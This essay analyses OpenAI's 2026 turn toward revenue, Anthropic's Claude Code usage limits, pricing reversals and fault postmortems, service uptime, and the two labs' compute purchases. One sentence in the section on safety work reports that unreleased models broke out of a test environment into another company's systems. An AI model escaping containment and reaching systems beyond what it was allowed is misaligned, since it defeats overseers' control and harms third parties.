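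He also told staff to plan most projects over about six months, saying "two years is an eternity in AI", but made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development. OpenAI would keep investing in general reasoning models, which he expected to be its most important source of revenue over the next two years. According to *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026), he asked staff to accept the pressures of "running a disciplined business" but resist any that get in the way of the mission.

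Discounting works like compound interest in reverse. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million a year from now, and a larger one would bring in $200 million three years from now. At a discount rate of 50% a year, the $100 million is worth about $67 million today ($100 million ÷ 1.5). The $200 million has to be divided by 1.5 three times, once for each year, which makes it worth about $59 million today.

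| Annual discount rate | Quick project: $100 million in one year | Larger project: $200 million in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $91 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $67 million | $59 million |

The quick project is worth more at any discount rate above about 41%. A rate of 50% would be far too high for a bridge or a power station, but it is easier to defend in AI because it has the same effect as a one-in-three chance each year that a rival's new model makes the project worthless.

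Press accounts of the memo don't give the discount rate OpenAI will use, which can determine how projects rank. The six-month planning rule may matter more, because a team that plans only six months ahead may never propose a large, distant project. With discounting alone, such a project could still rank first if its expected revenue were high enough.

Choosing revenue over profit is odd for a company losing this much money. By revenue, a service that takes in $100 million and costs $120 million to run would rank above one that takes in $60 million and costs $10 million. Brockman partly addressed this by saying that using compute more efficiently would free chips for work that earns money, but a team can still look good on his measure by selling something below cost.

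Free users are also difficult to value in this way. In September Brockman had called ChatGPT's billion users "an investment" that would pay off as models improved, and he could be right. If each of the 1.1 billion people who don't pay eventually brought in $10 a year from ads, OpenAI would earn $11 billion a year. But a manager has to guess the ad revenue per user, while a signed contract with a bank has a set price. People who want approval for a project have a reason to guess high.

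Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, advised corporate buyers to focus most on Brockman's statement that OpenAI would sometimes build first for those "who can pay for a new capability". The free and cheap plans will stay, but their users may wait longer for new features.

Safety work is even harder to fit into a revenue forecast. In the summer OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. A pause like that lowers expected revenue immediately, while its benefit is preventing an accident. On safety matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, but most product decisions never reach them. A product team that follows Brockman's measure will therefore need someone else to decide when it should stop for safety reasons.

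### Discipline or a late response?

Parekh sees the changes of 2026 as OpenAI's deliberate turn from a research lab with celebrity executives into an operating company run by one person and focused on revenue. The speed of the closures gives this view some support. OpenAI gave up on Sora less than six months after launching the app, losing a famous partner and a promised $1 billion. Zuckerberg, by comparison, kept funding the metaverse for years.

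Landymore is less generous and contrasts OpenAI's "scattershot approach" with Anthropic's leaner business. The order of events mostly supports this view. OpenAI first tried to narrow its work in December 2025, in reaction to Google. It turned decisively to coding only after Claude Code had become a leading tool for developers. Brockman told Stratechery there was "some truth" in the criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents.

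Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI was probably smaller than in the headline figures. In August Anthropic's revenue run-rate was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, but Anthropic reports revenue gross. OpenAI's sales also look larger on that basis, which is why a figure of $70 billion circulated in September. Even so, Constantin reports that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter.

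OpenAI could have seen some of this coming. Anthropic published the Claude Code figure in the same month that OpenAI launched Sora and its shopping service. Defending ChatGPT was reasonable, since it had hundreds of millions of users and Google was catching up. Launching an expensive video app was harder to justify, because OpenAI was already complaining of a chip shortage. The 2026 change of direction therefore looks like a late response, carried out with some discipline.

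The evidence on whether the move worked has already shifted once. In August, Parekh pointed out that OpenAI was closing the gap for the first time that year, but by December its sales had stalled. A cheaper model was part of the reason for the summer's growth, so that growth was poor evidence for closing Sora. The stall is also poor evidence against closing it if a disappointing model was the cause.

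### The case for experimenting

ChatGPT began as an experiment that would have struggled to pass Brockman's new test. Before its release in November 2022, a manager would probably have forecast very little revenue from it over the next six months. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers before the release and had to pay them to use ChatGPT. The company already had GPT-4, a much better model, and mainly wanted practice at running a public service before releasing GPT-4. Brockman did not expect people to love the older model behind ChatGPT.

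A company that runs many experiments should also expect most of them to fail. Suppose it tries ten ideas at $50 million each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1 billion. It spends $500 million and earns $1 billion on average, so the plan is good. There is still a 35% chance that all ten fail, in which case outsiders would call the company unfocused. The closure of Sora, Atlas and the shopping service doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was wrong to try them.

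This argument is weaker when the experiments compete for the same scarce resource. ChatGPT's first version needed few chips until it became popular. A video app uses a lot of compute for each free user, so every new Sora user left less compute for Codex. OpenAI could have tested Sora with a small group, or charged enough to cover its costs, and still learned many of the same things.

OpenAI's history also offers a good reason to close projects. It shut its first robotics team in 2020, when it had too little data from robots and saw a faster route to general AI elsewhere. It put more effort into large language models and released ChatGPT two years later. Brockman's exceptions for drug development and general models leave room for another bet of that size. It is less clear who at OpenAI can now get chips for a small, odd project with no sales forecast.

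## Anthropic's usage limits, price changes and service faults

Claude Code, the coding agent that OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to match, was hard for Anthropic to price and to keep running well. From August 2025 Anthropic repeatedly changed what subscribers got for their money, and abandoned two of these changes within weeks. It also published two long explanations of why Claude had been giving worse answers.

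### Why heavy users cost more than they pay

Claude subscribers pay a fixed monthly price of $20 for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for one of the two Max plans. Fixed prices work well enough for a chatbot, because people can only type and read so fast. A coding agent can work through the night, and one engineer can run several at once, so the heaviest users can cost a lab many times what they pay.

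Suppose ten people each pay a lab $200 a month. Eight of them use $50 of compute each, one uses $400 and one uses $2,000. The lab takes in $2,000 and spends $2,800, although it makes a profit on eight of its ten customers. It could respond in several ways:

| Response | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2,000 | $2,800 | −$800 |
| Raise the price to $280; four light users leave | $1,680 | $2,600 | −$920 |
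| Cap each user at $500 of compute; nobody leaves | $2,000 | $1,300 | +$700 |
| Charge by the token at cost plus 25%; use stays the same | $3,500 | $2,800 | +$700 |
| Bar the outside tool the heaviest user relies on; that user leaves | $1,800 | $800 | +$1,000 |

A higher price can make the loss bigger, because light users get the least for their money and are the most likely to leave. Charging by the token solves the problem in theory, but people tend to try fewer things when they can see the charges adding up. Most customers aren't affected by a cap or by a ban on outside tools, which often run unattended for hours and which the lab can't redesign to use fewer tokens. But both measures annoy the lab's most enthusiastic customers, who may be the ones recommending it to their employers.

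Anthropic may charge some subscribers far less than their usage would cost at its API prices. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who pays $800 a month for several Max accounts and estimates that the same tokens would cost about $12,000 through Anthropic's API, which charges developers by the token. Anthropic loses money on this customer if serving the tokens costs more than a fifteenth of the API price, which seems likely. The loss would be smaller than the $11,200 difference between the two amounts, because the API price includes a profit.

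### Caps, outside tools and two reversals

In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits to Claude Code on 28 August. Claude Code already had a limit that reset every five hours, but someone who ran agents around the clock could use up one allowance after another. Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and said one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. That plan would allow 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4, the largest. A week has 168 hours, so a user could reach the Sonnet 4 limit only by running more than one agent at once, while one engineer could reach the Opus 4 limit in a working week.

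In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on a Claude subscription. In April it began charging separately, by the token, for the use of other outside tools. The developer Junaid (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* that Anthropic had also charged some people who weren't using such tools, because its software looked for a file with a certain name in the user's folder.

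On 13 May Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% for two months. The same day, it said that from 15 June subscriptions would stop covering automated use, meaning agents built with its Agent SDK, a software kit, or started by a script instead of by hand. Subscribers would get a monthly credit for this use equal to the price of their plan, then pay full API prices. Junaid quotes an estimate from Zed, which makes a code editor, that subscriptions had been giving heavy users 15 to 30 times as much as the same money would buy through the API. At the low end, someone on the $200 plan whose automated work would cost $3,000 a month at API prices would have gone from paying $200 to $3,000.

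Anthropic halted the change in June, but Junaid wrote on 6 July as though it had gone ahead, so the news evidently hadn't reached every customer. In July Anthropic began metering subscribers' use of its Fable 5 model, and paddo reports that it reversed that decision within two weeks. These reversals saved customers money but made costs hard to predict for a small company that had built its automation on a subscription.

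### From 100 to 150 to 125

Anthropic first said that the 50% boost would end on 13 July. According to paddo, it then moved the date to 19 July, then 31 August, then 13 September. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), a help page from 18 July, gives a different date, 19 August.

If the original weekly limit is set at 100, the boost raised it to 150, and on 29 August Anthropic announced a permanent limit of 125 from 14 September. The new limit is 25% above the original and about 17% below the boosted level. For a subscriber who uses the whole allowance, a 17% cut at the same monthly fee is equivalent to a 20% price rise per unit of usage, since 150 ÷ 125 = 1.2. The cut did not affect subscribers who never used more than 125.

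Anthropic's developer account on X, @ClaudeDevs, opened a thread by announcing the 25% increase. In a second post, Anthropic acknowledged that the change was a 17% reduction from that day's limits. The first post had 5.4 million views, and X users attached a Community Note, a feature for adding context to posts. The developer Reece (2026) had to read the announcement several times before concluding, "It's actually bad news." One reaction on Hacker News was "a straightforward lie".

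When paddo checked, the original thread was still up and both posts had gone out in the same minute, although some articles had reported that Anthropic deleted the thread and admitted the cut only after people noticed. Anthropic therefore didn't lie, but it put the flattering number where most people would see it. paddo suggests that Anthropic could have said that the boost was ending, that it was keeping half of it, and what a week would look like on each plan. The last of these would have helped most. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, points out that Anthropic published no token figures for the new limits, so subscribers can't check what they are getting.

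In paddo's view, the real mistake came in May, because subscribers come to see a promotion that lasts four months as the normal product. This is a little harsh. Saini reports that Anthropic chose the new limits after working out how much it could sustain, and it may not have known that in May. A temporary boost is a reasonable way to share spare capacity, and Anthropic had said in the terms that limits would return to their old level, so subscribers ended up with more than it had promised. The repeated extensions are harder to defend, because each one gave people more reason to plan their work around the boosted level of 150.

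Anthropic had also promised changes that would "make it feel like you're getting more from Claude". In October it removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers on the $200 plan, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*. Prices and weekly limits stayed the same, so those customers could choose more freely when to use their allowance but didn't get a larger one.

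### Three faults in the summer of 2025

The first weekly limits took effect in the same week that Claude's answers got noticeably worse. Anthropic blamed three server faults and denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains the faults in unusual detail.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started mistakenly sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that were being prepared for very long inputs, which led to worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

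On 25 August a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious errors.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks at random from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug. In late August engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

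Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different systems. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. It published the postmortem on 17 September.

In an earlier notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the longest-running fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. In the postmortem, it disclosed that about 30% of Claude Code users had sent at least one message that went to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true, because if one request in 100 goes wrong at random, about 30% of people who send 36 requests will have at least one go wrong.

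Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Three more in the spring of 2026

Complaints started again in early March 2026. This time the causes were changes to Claude Code and related products, and developers who used the API directly were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

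| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks for less time by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Claude forgets its earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Claude has to keep its answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default "effort" setting from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and gave slightly worse results. A message in Claude Code explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

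The second was a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once to make resuming cheaper, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. If so, those users were using more of their allowance to get worse work.

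Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of Claude Code all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of them. Many employees were also using a different version of the program from the one customers had.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a problem. It later ran a broader set of tests, found that scores fell by 3% on one of them, and removed the instruction immediately.

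About seven weeks passed between the first complaints and the postmortem of 23 April. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during a fault, not just a detailed account weeks later. Anthropic had announced the effort change, but users had no way of knowing about the memory bug when they ran into it.

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits. It also said that more employees would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every change to Claude's standing instructions more broadly and introduce risky changes gradually. It had started the @ClaudeDevs account to explain its decisions better, and the account announced the new weekly limits in August.

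The remedies from 2025 mostly addressed server faults, so they might not have caught a bad instruction in Claude Code. But both times users noticed a problem that Anthropic's tests had missed, much as OpenAI's tests had missed GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic started investigating sooner the second time, in early March, but took more than a month to fix the first two problems.

Anthropic also repeated that it never intentionally makes its models worse. That is true of the models themselves, but the company knowingly chose a default setting that gave slightly worse answers. Subscribers who missed the message got less thinking from the model for the same price.

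### Comparing uptime

Uptime is the share of the time that a service is working. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives figures from the two companies' status pages for roughly the same 90 days, up to early September 2026:

| Service | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 99.4% (13 hours down) | 99.64% (8 hours) |
| API | 99.5% (11 hours) | 99.94% (just over 1 hour) |
| Coding agent | 99.44% (12 hours) | 100% |

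Anthropic did worse on all three, but it had improved since the spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reported that Anthropic's API was up 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April. That is about 20 hours of disruption, which the report called substandard for business software. The monitoring service Pingoru recorded 44 incidents affecting the Claude chatbot in July and nine in September.

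There is less evidence about other labs. Tomas, in *AI Systems Status Report January 2026*, counted 24 incidents on Anthropic's status page that month, 14 on OpenAI's and none for Gemini or xAI. But a low count can also mean that a lab announces fewer of its faults. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. Google posted no outage notice for Gemini that day, although about 500 people reported problems to the website Downdetector.

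Ookla, which runs Downdetector, counted days on which users reported more than ten times as many problems with a service as on its median day. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 such days, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. This method penalises fast-growing services, because the same fault produces more complaints when more people are using them, but growth alone probably can't explain the gap between Claude and ChatGPT.

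The ranking can also depend on what counts as downtime. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* counted each service as down whenever its company had any incident open, however minor. By that measure, Claude was up 79.85% of the time over 90 days and ChatGPT 73.41%. One of ChatGPT's incidents stayed open for more than 93 hours, but an open incident may affect only one feature.

OpenAI's overall uptime figure for ChatGPT has a similar problem, because it apparently adds up failures in different features. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT at 99.26% when none of its 16 components was below 99.55% and ordinary conversations were at 99.95%. If the September figure was calculated the same way, people who only wanted to chat lost less than the eight hours in the table.

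Labs write their own status pages and often report a problem only after users have noticed it. The uptime percentages are averages across all models and types of customer, and they don't measure the quality of answers or count time lost to usage limits. A subscriber who reaches the weekly limit on a Thursday may have to stop work or pay extra, but the status page will still show Claude Code as working.

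### Did customers leave?

Anthropic's sales show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. Claude Code's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025, two months after the first postmortem, and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and late May, a period that included the second set of faults. Mowshowitz noted that growth slowed in the third quarter, but OpenAI was also selling a cheaper model by then, so the slowdown can't be attributed to limits or faults alone.

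Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This figure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so it can be high even when many of them have left. For example, if ten customers each paid $100 last year, and five have since left while the other five now pay $1,800 each, the group's total has risen from $1,000 to $9,000 and retention is 900%.

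The average is also weak evidence about individual subscribers, because many of them could have cancelled without much effect on total sales. About 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. Anthropic earns more from its API than from subscriptions, and API customers have no weekly allowance and were not affected by the faults of spring 2026.

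The developer paddo argues that professionals responded to the July metering by paying for three or four AI services at once, and that the September cut encouraged them to do more of their work with OpenAI's Codex. If so, Anthropic would keep their subscription fees for the time being, and the lost work wouldn't appear in any count of cancellations. This is one person's impression, but Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was courting frustrated developers and presenting itself as the steadier choice.

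Large customers complained about cost instead. In June an early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude, according to *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The article also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

Fast growth excuses some of the poor service. Anthropic was short of compute, so it had to limit use or turn customers away. It also ran Claude on three kinds of chip, partly to get enough capacity, which gave its engineers more to test. But growth doesn't explain why employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, or why Anthropic took seven weeks to give a full explanation.

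Rising sales also don't prove that Anthropic was right to accept so many faults. Customers may have stayed because they thought Claude was the best model for coding, and they may tolerate fewer faults if a rival catches up. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI use as still partly subsidised and predicted that public investors would push Anthropic to charge more realistic prices. Customers who put up with outages on a heavily discounted plan may be less forgiving when they pay the full cost.

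## How much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to buy

Anthropic limited its customers' use of Claude because it had ordered too little compute a year or two earlier. It buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), and some of its contracts for power and buildings run for 20 years. A lab therefore has to guess well in advance how many customers it will have.

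### The newsvendor rule

A newspaper seller has a similar problem every morning. She has to order papers before she knows how many people will want one, and yesterday's papers are nearly worthless. The standard solution, known as the newsvendor rule, compares the profit she loses on each paper she is short with the money she loses on each paper left over. She should keep buying until the chance that she can meet all the demand equals:

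loss per unit short ÷ (loss per unit short + loss per unit unused)

Suppose a unit of compute costs a lab 60 and earns 100 if a customer uses it. Each unit of demand the lab can't meet costs it 40 in lost profit, and each unused unit costs it 60. The formula gives 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4, so the lab should buy enough for a 40% chance of meeting all demand. If it could resell unused capacity for 50, each unused unit would cost only 10, and the target would rise to 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The last column below assumes that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 units.

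| | Loss per unit short | Loss per unit unused | Target chance of meeting demand | Units to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resale | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 140 |
| Resale at 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 180 |

In the first case, a lab with 140 units gains nothing on average by buying one more. The extra unit has a 60% chance of earning a profit of 40 and a 40% chance of losing 60, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 24. This makes 140 the right amount to buy, even though the lab has a 60% chance of running short. A shortage therefore doesn't prove that a lab bought too little.

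The target also falls if the lab can rent more compute at short notice. If it could always rent extra units for 80 each, being short would cost it only 20 a unit, and the target would be 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25.

The rule doesn't account for bankruptcy. It averages good years with bad ones, but a lab that goes bankrupt in a bad year never reaches the good ones. It also doesn't account for rivals, who may keep the customers a lab turns away. Rivals affect resale too, because if demand for AI falls, every lab will try to sell capacity at once. If the lab in the second case bought 180 units and demand was only 100, it would expect to lose 800 after reselling the other 80 units, but it would lose 4,800 if nobody wanted to buy them.

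Compute for research doesn't fit the rule well either, because it has no customers to count. Tully reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that money trained the models Anthropic sold in 2026, but a manager who looked only at that quarter's sales would have bought no compute. Research can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

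### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. As part of it, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle. By early November it had also agreed to buy $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. OpenAI also had looser agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for chips that would draw 26 gigawatts of power. Nvidia said it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the equipment was installed.

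Altman put the whole programme at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The contracts with the four cloud companies came to about $610 billion, so more than half of his total was looser plans. He expected OpenAI to end 2025 with an annual revenue run-rate above $20 billion and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion of revenue could make such commitments. Altman replied by offering to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said OpenAI was in no position to make the commitments. That November, HSBC's analysts estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, even if its sales grew very fast. Other critics disliked the Nvidia deal because it was circular: Nvidia would give OpenAI money to buy Nvidia's chips.

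Altman gave a better answer on 6 November, when he wrote that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that having too little would hurt it more. This is close to the newsvendor argument for buying a lot, and like that argument, it doesn't address HSBC's objection that OpenAI might run out of money before the demand arrived.

The day before, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could "backstop" borrowing for AI chips. Under a backstop, taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower can't, so the lenders accept a lower interest rate. The borrower has a reason to buy more chips because it keeps any profit but bears only part of any loss. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar quickly said that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word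 had muddied her point. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

But OpenAI had written to the White House on 27 October asking the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and to offer manufacturers loans or loan guarantees. Altman distinguished between guaranteeing a factory that serves a whole industry and guaranteeing OpenAI's own data centres. The distinction is fair, though OpenAI would also have gained from cheaper equipment. Friar's remark also suggests that she, as OpenAI's finance chief, doubted whether private lenders would fund the plan cheaply.

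### Smaller plans and undisclosed terms

CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered several more years, and OpenAI would probably have spent the most in the last of them, so the cut was smaller than the difference between the two figures. That month Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, instead of up to $100 billion in stages. In March Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. But OpenAI was still buying more from some suppliers, and added $100 billion to its Amazon contract.

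In *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), AIStockWire, a newsletter that tracks these contracts, counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI deals in November 2026. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of that amount, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could leave its contracts cheaply or would owe nearly all the money.

Oracle announced in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded and that any report to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). Oracle has a strong reason to sound confident because OpenAI is such a large customer. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports a more independent view from Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein. He saw little near-term danger to the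 large cloud companies but more to firms that only rent out compute, because they rely on expensive borrowing and continued demand.

### Why Anthropic bought less

Anthropic also signed large contracts in late 2025, including one for $30 billion with Microsoft, but its total was far smaller than OpenAI's. At the end of the year, it had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started.

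At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei explained why he was cautious about buying compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he reasoned that too little could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. The company therefore planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab that bought compute expecting tenfold growth every year could go bankrupt if the growth came one year late.

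By the newsvendor rule, buying only enough for the 10th percentile of demand makes sense if an unused unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. In the example without resale, an unused unit costs only one and a half times as much. Amodei more likely meant that Anthropic bought no more than it could pay for in a year when demand was that low, which would let it buy more as it raised more money. Under either reading, Anthropic had chosen a plan that would usually leave it short of computing power.

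Anthropic was soon very short of computing power. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April 2026. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, then announced a deal for Google's chips. Anthropic described the deal as its largest compute commitment so far and a continuation of its "disciplined approach". Tom's Hardware pointed out that some of the capacity depended on Anthropic's continued commercial success. This condition limited the risk, but the chips would not start arriving until 2027, and Anthropic's customers wanted compute immediately.

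### Renting from SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Nvidia chips in the data centres that SpaceX had built for Grok. InterCapital, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would pay up to $45 billion over the full term, or about $3.75 billion if it gave notice immediately.

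The notice period works like a high resale price in the newsvendor rule, because Anthropic can stop paying for capacity it doesn't need. It could therefore afford to rent more than it could under a fixed contract. But SpaceX can also give notice, for instance if Grok becomes popular or another customer offers more. Anthropic would then have three months to replace the chips, much less time than it usually needs to buy compute.

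The two companies kept expanding their deals, which by October allowed Anthropic to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Buying compute late was expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that its revenue grew by about 47% between those quarters while its bill for compute and infrastructure grew by about 77%. Part of the cost of Amodei's caution is the difference between the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute and the price of the same capacity under a long contract. If short-term compute cost a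 third more, for example, that difference was about $1.25 billion. Anthropic also lost whatever its customers would have spent without usage limits, which nobody outside the company can measure.

### Many totals from one company

Readers of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus disagreed by hundreds of billions of dollars about how much compute the company had agreed to buy. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion. Tully gave $441 billion, and Mowshowitz gave roughly $800 billion. A month earlier, a Reuters article published as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* had given $518 billion from a confidential draft. They were counting different things:

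| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues; Forlini | Future compute and infrastructure deals that start in 2026 or 2027 |
| $441 billion | Tully | The non-cancellable 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion |
| $518 billion | KSL | Expected spending with six partners in the September draft, including deals Anthropic can cancel |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031 |
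| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Probably purchase commitments and leases that hadn't started, including later additions |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations in the amended filing of 10 November |

The $518 billion total is the easiest to check. Anthropic's minimum payments were $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. Chip leases connected with Broadcom added $161.2 billion. Deals with SpaceX's AI business added as much as $84.5 billion, and an AMD deal added about $20 billion. The total includes all of the SpaceX spending, although Anthropic could cancel most of it on 90 days' notice.

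Forlini wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025, but that can't be right if its purchase commitments and future leases came to no more than about $105 billion on that date. The $417 billion probably covers agreements signed afterwards.

Mowshowitz's figure is close to the sum of three amounts that Global Data Center Hub found in the filing. At the end of June Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and it later added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. These add up to about $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so the sum may count some money twice. The October prospectus left the overall total blank, but on 2 November Anthropic disclosed obligations of $895.4 billion, which rose to $900.9 billion eight days later.

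The non-cancellable amount is the best starting point for working out what Anthropic would owe if its growth stopped. The biggest total and the extra Google chips are more useful for judging how large it plans to become. 22V Research (2026) estimated from the announced deals that Anthropic's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade.

Anthropic can end its "non-cancellable" contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. But if Anthropic uses less than it promised, it has to pay Google and Amazon the difference.

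Suppliers and lenders share some of the remaining risk. Epoch AI describes one deal in which investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo lend up to $34.5 billion to a separate company. That company buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loan. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the chips they could seize stay roughly in proportion to what they have lent. Broadcom also backs the loan and would have to step in if Anthropic stopped paying.

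### What each lab knew when it signed

Dividing a lab's commitments by its annual pace of sales gives a rough measure of how far ahead it was buying:

| | Commitments | Annual pace of sales | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | About $610 billion in cloud contracts | $20 billion | 30 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | Up to $105 billion | $9 billion | 12 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $730 billion | $50 billion | 15 |
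| Anthropic, November 2026 | $901 billion | $68 billion | 13 |

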